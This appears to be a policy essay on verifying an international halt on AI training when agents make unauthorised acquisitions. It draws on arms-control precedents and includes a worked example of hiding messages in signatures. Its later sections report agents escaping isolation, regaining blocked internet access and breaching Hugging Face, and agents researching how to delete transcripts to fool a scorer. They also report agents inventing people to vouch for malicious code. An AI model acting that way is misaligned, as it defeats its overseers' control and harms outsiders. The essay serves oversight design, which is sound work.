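| **The harness** | Its code and an attestation report | Model weights and most prompts |
| **All acquisitions by one agent** | Every account and credential the agent could use, and every route out of its servers | The purpose of each purchase |
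| **No unrecorded agents** | Location and number of machines, with network and power connections | Research results |

Checks further down the table require much more information. An inspector could check one rental using a few lines of text, but ruling out unrecorded agents requires something close to a map of the company's computers. Such a map would also help a foreign intelligence service plan an attack.

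A *zero-knowledge proof* lets one party prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In Cankaya's notation, the developer proves that it knows some secret data *w* for which a public calculation *C* gives a certain result *y* from a public input *x*:

*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*.

In the rental example, *x* could be the root of the developer's log, and *w* the entries. The calculation would confirm that the entries produce that root, add up the rentals that overlap, and test whether the total ever exceeds 200. The verifying state would learn the answer without seeing the sizes or dates of the rentals. But a zero-knowledge proof does not make the log any more complete. If the developer left out the third rental, the proof would correctly show that the two logged rentals peaked at 200.

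Proofs about AI models themselves require far more computing. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best zero-knowledge checks as thousands of times slower than running the model. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a model and then prove that a reply came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the overhead as 70 to 95 times.

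If cost rises by the same factor, proving every reply would be infeasible, but proving one in 1,000 would add about 7% to 10% to the cost, which is roughly Cankaya's upper limit. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. In an acquisition, they could link a message that orders accelerators to the model named in the grant. They would not reveal a message that the developer never submitted.

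The auditing environment offers another way to keep secrets, without a mathematical proof. The developer and provider would put the log, bill and grants into the sealed machines, which would release only "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The verifying state could still try to cheat by making its computers disagree with the others, and Cankaya calculates that each fault triggered this way could leak one bit. The two sides would therefore set a limit on faults and investigate if it was exceeded.

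### An inspection with most of the evidence removed

A recent assessment of Anthropic shows how secrecy can limit an inspection even when the company cooperates. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that staff from the evaluation group METR worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

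METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

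METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. When a rule depends on a threshold, an accurate summary can still leave out uncertainty about whether that threshold has been crossed.

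A committee of the British parliament then asked for the full assessment. White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that it could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, answered the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne said that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but did not prevent the company from disclosing it confidentially to a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

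No treaty required Anthropic to show its evidence to anyone, and Britain is not a rival of the United States. China could hardly expect better access to an American developer without a binding agreement, nor could the United States expect it from a Chinese one. A halt agreement should therefore list the facts that a developer may never redact. For an acquisition, these could be the grant, the agent's identifier, the amount, the account and the times. They reveal much less than research data, although a complete list of a developer's rentals would still show a rival how fast its computing was growing.

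Inspectors should also register a hash of their full report before the company redacts it. If the company later discloses the report to a court, a committee or another government, the recipient can check that nobody has altered it.

### People who know what the records leave out

To falsify a bill, someone at the developer has to ask for a charge to be removed, someone at the provider has to remove it, and an official may have to instruct the inspectors. Any of these people could report the falsification to the verifying state.

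Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for a wide range of claims. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because the outcome depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. If *k* people know about a cover-up and each has an independent chance *q* of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. With *q* at 5%, the chance is 64% for 20 people but 23% for five. People under the same government don't decide independently, since one well-publicised arrest could silence them all. Hiding a rental of 60 accelerators might take only two or three people, whereas a secret training run would need many more.

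Whistleblowers also may not be able to report the acquisition that triggers a halt, because the operator didn't know about it. On 5 March, there may be no one at the developer who can tell the verifying state about the third rental. Employees would know about weaknesses in the recording system, though. An engineer might know that some agents run outside the approved harness, that several share one account, or that a manager turned off logging to save money. Staff could report these weaknesses before anything had gone wrong, and inspectors would then know where to look.

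Interviews can reveal the same information even if no one volunteers it. Inspectors could separately ask engineers, accountants and data-centre technicians which accounts the agents use and how someone could start an agent without the harness. They could then compare the answers with one another and with the registered list of agents. Even a rehearsed story is harder to keep consistent when inspectors choose whom to question. Baker and colleagues mention that better lie detection might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

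The host state can threaten anyone who talks, so a whistleblower needs a channel that neither the employer nor the government can read. Baker and colleagues favour reports that are confidential and limited to violations of the agreement, which would also make it harder for staff to leak trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. For serious cases, the agreement might have to offer whistleblowers and their families a home abroad, which a host state would be reluctant to allow.

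A verifying state could also invent a whistleblower to get its rival's training halted. A whistleblower's report should therefore give inspectors the right to demand particular records, such as the provider's usage record for 5 March, and a halt should depend on what inspectors find in them.

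## What arms control learned about trusting another state's records

Governments had to decide whether to believe records from a rival's territory long before AI agents existed. In the early 1970s, American engineers designed seismic stations to stand on Soviet soil and report nuclear tests. Twenty years later, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked North Korea's and South Africa's accounts of their nuclear past against uranium, plutonium and old records.

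### Seismic data from the host's soil

An underground nuclear explosion can look like an earthquake on a distant seismometer. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts how this ambiguity held up a complete test ban in 1963. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, but the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

Seismic stations inside the Soviet Union would have helped, but each side had reason to distrust them. Gustavus Simmons worked on the problem at Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory. His paper *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* explains that the *monitor* (the United States) had to know that nobody had altered the readings. The *host* (the Soviet Union) had to be able to read everything the station sent, to be sure it wasn't transmitting intelligence along with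 the seismic data. The usual military method protected a message from forgery by encrypting all of it, which the host could not accept.

In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues found a compromise that used a single secret key:

1. The station sends its readings unencrypted, followed by a short code that it computes from all the readings with the secret key.
2. The host reads the readings immediately but cannot yet check the code.
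3. The monitor recomputes the code with its own copy of the key. If the codes match, the host has not changed the readings.
4. The monitor gives the host the key. The host recomputes the code and confirms that it contains no hidden message.

The host has to wait for the key because anyone who holds it can produce a valid code for false readings. The designers could shorten the wait to little more than a satellite round trip by changing keys after every block of data.

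This arrangement satisfies the monitor and, after a short delay, the host, but it cannot settle a dispute between them. If the monitor published readings that showed a test, the host could reply that the monitor had used its key to fake them, and no outsider could tell who was lying. Simmons thought this tolerable if the monitor meant to respond alone, as the United States did in 1962 when it resumed atmospheric tests after the Soviet Union broke a moratorium. A monitor that wanted to persuade the United Nations would need better evidence.

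Public-key signatures solve only part of the problem. The station can sign with a private key, which it erases if it detects tampering, and the host can check each message immediately with the public key. But the monitor built the station and knows the private key, so the host can still claim that the monitor forged a message. Simmons proposed putting three separate devices in the station, one built by the monitor, one by the host and one by an arbiter. Each party keeps its own private key, and everyone gets all three public keys. An outsider accepts a reading only if its signatures pass the checks with all three keys.

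| Who cheats | What happens |
|---|---|
| **The monitor alone** | It cannot forge a reading without the other two keys |
| **The host alone** | It cannot forge one either, and publishing its own key does not let it disown a genuine reading |
| **The host and the arbiter** | The monitor still knows which readings are genuine but may be unable to convince anyone else |
| **All three** | They can forge readings |

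The same design could protect an agent's orders. Three devices at the cloud provider could sign every order as it arrived, so that neither government could invent the order for 60 accelerators or disown it. However, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, which summarises nearly two decades of this work, assumes that a data acquisition system already exists and that cheating can occur only through manipulation of its data. A seismometer in a sealed borehole nearly meets that assumption, but a provider's ordering system does not, because the provider could fill an order without passing it to the three devices.

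### Messages hidden inside signatures

The host's demand that nothing else leave the station was harder to meet than it looked. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery of this problem to a plan the United States considered in 1978 to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages needed signatures that the Soviet Union could verify and the United States could not forge. Simmons realised that such signatures could carry hidden information, and ten bits are enough to identify one silo among 1,000.

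*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) starts with a simple case in which two different encrypted messages decrypt to the same seismic reading. The host decrypts whichever one the station sends, sees the expected reading and accepts it. The receiver also notices which of the two was sent, and so learns one extra bit.

Real signature schemes can hide much more, because many let the signer choose a random number. In the ElGamal scheme, the public values are a prime *p* and a number *w*, and the private key is *u*. To sign a message *m*, the signer picks a random *r*, computes *x* = *wʳ* mod *p*, and finds *y* from

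*m* = *ux* + *ry* mod (*p* − 1).

The signature is the pair (*x*, *y*). A cheating signer uses the secret message in place of *r*. A receiver who knows *u* can then solve the equation for *r*, while everyone else sees an ordinary, valid signature.

In a small example, *p* = 23, *w* = 5, *u* = 7, *m* = 13, and the hidden number is 3. Then *x* = 5³ mod 23 = 10, and solving 13 = 70 + 3*y* mod 22 gives *y* = 3. The receiver computes 13 − 70 = −57, which equals 9 mod 22, and divides by *y* to recover the hidden 3.

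A developer would face the same risk if a verifying state installed signing equipment in the developer's data centre. A signature with 256 bits of free choice can hide 32 bytes of data. At one signature an hour, the equipment could leak about 24 kilobytes over March. That is far too little to steal a large model, but a single signature could leak an encryption key. The developer could insist on a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message, so that the equipment could not hide data in its choice of signature.

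### How test-ban stations sign data today

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations. Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key methods for the network because many countries have to check the data. It also advised authenticating data at every critical station. The CTBTO says it adopted the US Digital Signature Standard for its stations in 1999. The standard originally used the DSA algorithm, and Simmons's *Subliminal Communication is Easy Using the DSA* (1994) had already shown how to hide messages in DSA signatures.

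Hardware tokens at the stations hold the private keys. The organisation's data centre checks the signature on each block of data and excludes blocks that fail from its search for possible explosions. Researchers have since found weaknesses in SHA-1, the hash function in the original standard. The CTBTO has added a newer signature method, ECDSA, which required updating the tokens' software and firmware. A large quantum computer could break ECDSA too, so the stations will need to change again. The parties to a halt agreement should plan for such changes before they install equipment in another country.

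Signatures are only one of the network's defences. *Putting the CTBT into Practice* points out that many stations cover the same ground, which makes it harder to hide an event by tampering with the data. Seismic waves from an explosion cross borders and reach stations that the host state does not control. By contrast, the order for 60 accelerators reached only one provider, so no second provider had evidence of it.

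### North Korea and the incomplete declaration

Under a system known as *safeguards*, the IAEA checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Each state first declares the material it has. In 1992 North Korea declared a small amount of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged reactor fuel in a single campaign in 1990. But the agency's samples indicated more than one campaign, and the plutonium did not match the waste that should have come from the same fuel.

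Samples can contradict a declaration in this way because plutonium keeps a kind of clock. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separating plutonium from spent fuel removes the americium, so the clock restarts at zero. After *t* years, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is approximately

2^(*t*/14) − 1.

An americium-241 to plutonium-241 ratio of 5% means that the operator separated the plutonium about a year ago, and 10% means about two years ago. If samples from one supposed batch give several ages, the operator must have separated plutonium more than once. North Korea could not change these ratios by rewriting its logbooks.

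The samples showed that the declared history was wrong, but not how much plutonium was missing. To find out, the agency asked to inspect two sites it suspected of holding waste. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The agency could not measure the missing plutonium without North Korea's cooperation.

In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a collection of recollections from PNNL, a US government laboratory, inspectors describe how North Korea and Iraq changed their work. They had concentrated on whether a declaration was *correct*, meaning that the state had what it said it had. They now also had to ask whether it was *complete*, with no undeclared material or activities. They remember a long discussion in the director general's office about whether correctness implied completeness. A record can be correct without being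 complete, as in the agent's log for March, which lists two real rentals but omits the third.

### South Africa and fifteen years of records

South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991 and signed a safeguards agreement that September. It had enriched uranium for years without full inspection, so IAEA members asked the agency to verify that South Africa's declaration was complete. *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995) reports that the work was complicated and depended on broad help from the South African authorities, because inspectors had to enter closed plants and read old operating records.

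The main test was a balance. An enrichment plant divides uranium into a small enriched product and a large amount of depleted uranium. The uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, has to end up somewhere:

U-235 fed in = U-235 in the product + U-235 in the depleted uranium + losses.

If a plant's records show more going in than coming out, someone may have hidden some of the product. South Africa first offered only the operating records of its pilot plant. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports that inspectors found this insufficient and obtained accounting records, import figures, the operating records of a second plant, and data on the pilot plant's electricity use since 1980. Safeguards rules required states to keep records for only five years, but many of these records went back to the mid-1970s. The inspectors made random checks across the whole set, studied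 periods when output had fluctuated, and measured the uranium.

The team also tested the paper. South Africa would not let the records leave the country but allowed the team to take samples. According to the PNNL recollections, the FBI and agencies from other countries dated the samples independently and got the same results. The inspector who reconstructed the plant's operations with a hand calculator was convinced instead by the record keepers' habits, which he had learned to recognise after long study and did not think anyone could fake.

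An agent's log has no ink to date, so a receipt from an outside party has to establish its date instead. Software also has no handwriting or personal habits for an inspector to recognise. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, human readers failed to detect most of the altered agent records.

#### What the inspectors could not settle

The uranium-235 did not balance at either enrichment plant, and the IAEA thought poor measurement might be the reason. Managers at the pilot plant had seen little financial value in the depleted uranium and had no formal programme for measuring it. An error of 0.03 percentage points in the uranium-235 content of 100 tonnes of depleted uranium shifts the balance by 30 kilograms. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as potentially enough for a bomb.

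South Africa also withheld shipping documents to protect the identity of its uranium suppliers. The other records were consistent with one another and with the declared production, and the authorities let the team visit every site it asked to see. In September 1992 the agency reported that it had "found no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete. This is a weaker claim than saying that the inventory was complete, but inspectors can support it when some discrepancies remain.

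South Africa's declared inventory did not show what the uranium had been for. On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had secretly built nuclear weapons and then destroyed them. Von Baeckmann and colleagues put the number of weapons at seven. Before the first inspections, South Africa had melted the bombs' uranium into ingots and declared it. Demetrius Perricos, who led the inspection team, recalls that without the announcement the agency would have had to raise the matter itself, because the country had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor needed. The agency had visited an air force range in the Kalahari in 1992 and found no evidence of nuclear testing. South Africa had prepared a test site there but never used it, so there was nothing for environmental samples to detect.

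Similarly, a complete list of an agent's rentals could show that the agent held 260 accelerators, but not why.

After the announcement, Perricos and a colleague spent about four days in a vault matching the numbers on surviving bomb parts to the weapons records. South Africa would not let them bring a team of weapons experts because it feared exposing the design. The inspectors then oversaw the burning of the records, so that nobody could use them to build another bomb. They could not prove that no copies existed, and nobody could repeat their check after the records were burned.

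### Which acquisitions have to balance

Nuclear inspectors can often measure what the records describe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for which equipment told missile types apart by the neutrons they emitted. Trained experts from either side could check such a reading against an objective standard. The paper finds no comparable way to detect an AI system's harmful outcomes in advance. Detecting an agent's acquisitions is easier, but how much easier depends on what it acquires.

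Money is the closest equivalent to uranium because accounts have to balance. Suppose the developer puts the agent's $36,000 into a separate bank account on 1 March. The agent's log shows $20,000 of spending, so $16,000 should remain, but the bank reports $8,500. The missing $7,500 reveals the third rental even if nobody has seen the provider's bill. The method fails if the agent pays from an undeclared account, or gets the computers on credit or in a free trial.

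Compute accounting is possible because computing power also has to balance. Passwords and access don't balance, because when an agent copies a password, the original stays where it was and no inventory shows anything missing.

Uranium can also be measured long after it is enriched. In 1992 inspectors could still measure uranium that South Africa had enriched in the late 1970s. But when the third rental ends on 7 March, the provider gives the 60 accelerators to another customer, and inspectors who visited in April would find 60 ordinary machines. Almost all the evidence has to come from records made at the time. If those records are missing or false, inspectors usually cannot take a sample instead.

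### Electricity, bills and network traffic

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) identifies computing hardware as one of the most promising points for verification, partly because frontier AI requires it. Chips also use electricity, which the South African inspectors found useful for checking a plant's production. Frequent meter readings would make an agent's rental easier to detect. At a provider with 1,000 accelerators, the third rental used 6% of capacity while the machines were running, but only 0.4% of capacity over the whole of March. An hourly meter might register the increase, especially if other customers' use was steady.

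The meter still would not show who was using the accelerators. South Africa's pilot plant only enriched uranium, so its electricity use gave some indication of how much it could have enriched. A data centre serves many customers, and its power use looks the same whether the agent or a hospital rents the machines. In a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, the extra 60 would be 0.06% of the total, and ordinary variation in power use would hide them.

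Outside detection is coarser still. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on an analysis in which governments could find hidden sites with computing power equal to about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The paper notes that this single analysis does not establish the smallest site governments could detect and offers little information about deliberate concealment. Sixty H100s would provide 0.6% of such a site's computing power. Physical monitoring could therefore help expose an agent that had built up a large secret cluster, but not one making its first few purchases.

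Unlike a power meter, bills can identify the customer, the number of machines and the times. Network traffic can show the order itself, if the monitor can read it. But a person can delete or invent both kinds of data, and physics doesn't force them to agree. Physical measurements can test whether the records are plausible. If the provider's records showed 60 accelerators idle on the night of 5 March but power meters showed them under heavy load, inspectors would have good reason to ask for the orders.

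Even this partial check is missing for credentials and access. Using a stolen password takes almost no electricity and may cost nothing, so an agreement would depend entirely on records from the systems the agent entered.

### What monitoring gives away

States usually refuse inspections because of what else the inspectors might learn. Daley argues that this problem escalates in AI, because a developer that fears spying provides less data, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads the other side to ask for more access. Better analysis can make the problem worse, because software that finds violations in the data can also reveal a laboratory's research schedule. Before handing over data, a state has to consider what a rival might learn from it with future systems.

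As a remedy, Daley proposes *filterability*, which means that the monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what left the building. It is "conjecture", in Daley's word, whether this can work for frontier computing against a hostile state. Filtering should be easier for acquisitions than for training runs, because an auditor needs few facts to judge a rental.

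*Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* describes the Red Box, an arms-control device that lets the host review sensor data and redact some of it before the monitor receives it. The monitor can still trust that the rest is authentic. A developer could use something similar to remove an agent's reasons for a purchase from a log while leaving the amount intact.

In a November 2026 paper from the Safe AI Forum, Shih and colleagues see both possibilities and limits in past cooperation between the United States and China. They expect verification to widen the range of risks on which the two countries could cooperate, because each could be more confident that the other was keeping its commitments. They propose combining approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and they want the two countries to develop the tools in ways that both can trust. The South African case supports that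 combination, because inspectors needed access to people and sites, records they could test, and material they could measure, and each made up for weaknesses in the others.

Joint technical work can start before governments agree on a treaty. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the test ban's monitoring system. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) also advises preparing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. Two decades would be far too slow for AI, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially. An early round could use the rental example unchanged, with one team hiding a purchase in a provider's records and teams from both countries trying to find it.

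## Deciding whether the halt trigger has been met

An auditor first compares the grants, notices and bills to determine whether the operator granted each acquisition and whether the operator received notice of it in time. Someone then has to decide from these findings whether training must stop.

### From two verdicts to one response

Each question can come out as yes, no or undecidable, so there are nine combinations. The table gives one possible set of responses.

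| | Operator notified in time | Notice undecidable | Operator not notified in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Granted** | None | Repair the notice records | Penalty for late reporting |
| **Grant undecidable** | End the acquisition or register a new grant | Inspection | Inspection |
| **Not granted** | End the acquisition by a deadline, or training halts | Inspection | Training halts |

The trigger applies only if both answers are no, so one firm yes lets training continue. If the verifying state's own list contains a grant that covers a rental, nobody has to track down a missing notice to decide about the halt. Missing records leave that decision open in only three of the nine cells.

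The deadline at the lower left closes the loophole in the trigger's literal wording. An operator that learns of the excess can continue training only if it shuts the excess down.

The third March rental was neither granted nor reported, so it belongs at the lower right. Applied strictly, the rule would stop frontier training over a $7,500 purchase. The drafters could set a minimum, say 100,000 ungranted accelerator-hours in a month across all of a developer's agents. The third rental used 3,000, so 34 rentals of that size would reach the minimum, and a single one would bring a smaller penalty than a halt.

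Credentials have no common unit for setting a minimum. One administrator password can give more access than a thousand ordinary ones, so the minimum would have to depend on what a credential unlocks. The system's owner knows that best, but may be a company that has nothing to do with the agreement.

### Who bears the doubt

Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the needed information, and whether such a gap should ever count as a violation. A halt agreement needs a rule for both. Suppose 1,000 cases are undecidable and 20 of them are real violations, and that an inspection identifies 95% of the real violations but wrongly reports a violation in 3% of the other cases.

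| Rule for an undecidable record | Violations missed | Wrongful halts | Short pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Treat it as a violation** | 0 | 980 | 0 |
| **Treat it as no violation** | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| **Inspect, and pause training meanwhile** | 1 | 29 | 1,000 |

Treating every gap in the logs as a violation gives developers the strongest reason to keep good records. But it would also let a rival, such as a government, stop a developer's training by breaking into its servers and deleting an hour of logs.

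Always treating missing records as no violation would reward anyone who loses a record. The number of violations would not stay at 20 for long, because developers with something to hide would blame storage failures for missing records. Agents could exploit the rule too. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had researched how to edit or delete their own transcripts to try to fool an automated scorer. Under this rule, an agent that deleted its transcripts would also protect its operator.

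Inspection misses only one violation and causes 29 wrongful halts instead of 980, but the 1,000 pauses would delay training. A five-day pause once a month would take 60 days out of a year's training, and a verifying state could raise doubtful cases just to slow a competitor. The two sides would probably bargain over a yearly quota, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over seismic inspections in 1963. They could also start by suspending the agent and freezing its accounts, and stop the training run only if the developer refused to let inspectors in.

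A pause can be short only if the inspection is quick. METR wants outside investigators of serious incidents to have complete transcripts, staff interviews, and the ability to run the models themselves, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That would take weeks, but the article adds that a narrower first investigation could establish basic facts sooner. For an acquisition, inspectors could start with the orders, grants and notices, and examine the agent's motives later.

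When an inspection is inconclusive, the fairest rule is probably to resolve the doubt against whoever controlled the missing record. If the developer lost its own log, it should be penalized, and a second loss within a year could count as a violation. If the gap is in the verifying state's list of grants, the developer should get the benefit of the doubt, because otherwise the state could put the developer in breach by losing a hash.

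The order to pause should also state what it does not establish. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what a record must preserve when an unsettled claim takes practical effect, requires such a statement. Without it, officials who open the file two years later could easily read "training paused, March" as proof of a breach.

### How much an adverse result proves

Even a firm verdict can be wrong. Consider 10,000 *flagged* cases, in which an auditor has some reason to look closer, such as a charge with no log entry. Assume that 2% are real violations, and that the check catches 95% of those and gives false alarms on 3% of the rest. The chance that an adverse result reflects a real violation is

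(0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.03) ≈ 39%.

The second column below assumes that half of the violators can falsify their records well enough to pass every time.

| | Genuine records | Half of violators can falsify |
|---|---|---|
| **Violations caught** | 190 | 95 |
| **False alarms** | 294 | 294 |
| **Chance that an adverse result is a real violation** | 39% | 24% |
| **Violations missed** | 10 | 105 |
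| **Innocent cases cleared** | 9,506 | 9,506 |
| **Chance that a clean result hides a violation** | 0.1% | 1.1% |

Most adverse results are false alarms because there are 49 innocent cases for every violation. Falsification lowers the value of an adverse result by less than half, but it makes a violation ten times as likely when the result is clean. A verifying state that suspects the host state of helping to falsify records should therefore worry more about the cases that pass than about the ones that fail.

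Halting on an adverse result alone makes sense only if a missed violation does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a wrongful halt (294 divided by 190). If half of the violators can falsify, that threshold rises to about 3.1. The two governments are unlikely to agree on the real ratio of harms, because the host state suffers most of the harm from a wrongful halt and the verifying state little of it.

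A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, about 181 of the 190 real violations fail again, but only nine of the 294 false alarms do. A case that fails both checks then has a 95% chance of being a violation. Independence is hard to achieve. If the first check compared the log with the provider's bill, the second should use a different source, such as the agent's bank balance or interviews with staff, because reading the same bill again would repeat the same mistakes.

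The assumed rates have some basis. Under rules fixed in advance, Dai and colleagues' software also caught 95% of planted alterations, with no false alarms. But nobody has measured how well auditors detect ungranted purchases, so the 2% is purely an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They obtained administrator access to servers at both companies, and credentials that users had exposed online. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) warns of "dangerous actions that no human directed". On the first question, OpenAI itself says that it authorized none of this.

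The second question is harder. According to OpenAI's technical report, warning signs reached its staff several times before anyone connected them with Hugging Face.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| **Late May** | An internal team saw an agent exchanging unapproved messages, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July response were unaware of the messages' significance |
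| **27 June** | An alert led responders to agents probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| **5 July** | Responders found that someone had gained administrator access to an internal service | Took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and resumed testing on 7 July |
| **19–20 July** | A new alert led to evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |
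| **25 July** | The investigation continued | Stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

The agents regained internet access on 8 July and compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI linked the agents to the compromise on 20 July, so its notice came more than a week late under the 24-hour rule from the March example. That puts the July acquisitions at the lower right of the response table, which means OpenAI would have had to halt if the trigger had been in force.

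Whether the halt trigger was met in late May depends on whose knowledge counts as the operator's. If any employee's knowledge is enough, OpenAI knew about the internet access and no halt follows. If notice has to reach a named person, OpenAI may not have known. The March notice rule names an employee for this reason, but a company could then protect itself by naming someone who seldom hears bad news. A better rule might start the deadline when anyone on the security staff has the facts, even if no leader has understood them.

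On 5 July, OpenAI did roughly what the lower-left cell requires when it found an ungranted acquisition and ended it the same day. Three days later, the agents were back on the internet by another route. Before running the agent again, an operator in this position should therefore also have to show that it knows how the agent got access and has closed that route.

#### Two incomplete sets of records

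Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion and concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but did not know which model powered it. OpenAI had transcripts of its agents but did not know what they had done. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face made the breach public, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's data.

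OpenAI and Hugging Face established the link by comparing what each had found. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's platform. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and it found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Neither company could have settled the case alone. They settled it within a day of OpenAI's alert because both wanted the answer and could call each other. Such cooperation would be much less likely if the victim had been a company in a rival state.

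Wijk and colleagues, working as outside investigators, then spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack. But OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or the earlier events in training. It is strong evidence of what the agents did, but the dates on which staff noticed something come only from OpenAI. A halt agreement depends on those dates as much as on the transcripts, so inspectors should have a right to see security alerts and staff messages about them.

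### Britain's AI Security Institute

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The institute had been running a hacking exercise on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

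AISI had deliberately given these agents internet access and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. Bhushan (2026) contrasts the two incidents in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*. OpenAI's agents defeated security controls, while AISI's used their existing access for purposes nobody intended.

Whether AISI authorized the agents' fake accounts depends on the default rule. If an agent may do anything its operator hasn't forbidden, the accounts were authorized. If it may gain only what a grant lists, as under the March credential, they were not. A halt agreement needs the second rule, because under the first, the operator with the vaguest instructions would have the fewest breaches.

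The records were better than in the OpenAI case. AISI had transcripts of all the runs and a network monitor that the agents did not control. GitHub, where the agents opened accounts, confirmed that some of their actions had broken its terms. The behaviour began on 25 July and AISI learned of it up to three days later, but it shut down every run within an hour of the alert. AISI says it intends to have METR review the incident independently.

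It is unclear whose training should stop. AISI, the operator, tests models rather than building frontier ones, so halting its training would achieve nothing. Anthropic trained Mythos 5 but did not run the exercise, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. If Anthropic had to halt anyway, a government could stop a foreign developer's training by running that developer's model carelessly. But if an outside operator's incident could never halt the developer's training, a developer could avoid halts by handing its riskiest agents to outside operators. The drafters might let such an incident trigger an inspection of the developer, and require a halt only if the same behaviour appeared in the developer's own tests.

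The incident also roughly shows how much the base rate matters. If the share of flagged cases that were violations were about 8% (ten of 122 runs) instead of 2%, an adverse result from the same check would mean a 73% chance of a real violation. But AISI's conditions were deliberately permissive, and the 8% rate is weak evidence about agents that buy computing time.

### Whether authorization is the right line

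The OpenAI incident offers some support for basing the halt trigger on authorization. The agents had made their first successful forbidden use of the internet, through OpenAI's internal service, by 26 May, more than six weeks before they compromised Hugging Face. A rule triggered by unauthorized access could have forced an investigation while the consequences were still small. It would not have required anyone to agree on how dangerous the model was, which two governments could argue about for months. Even trivial unauthorized access by an agent also shows that its operator's controls don't work.

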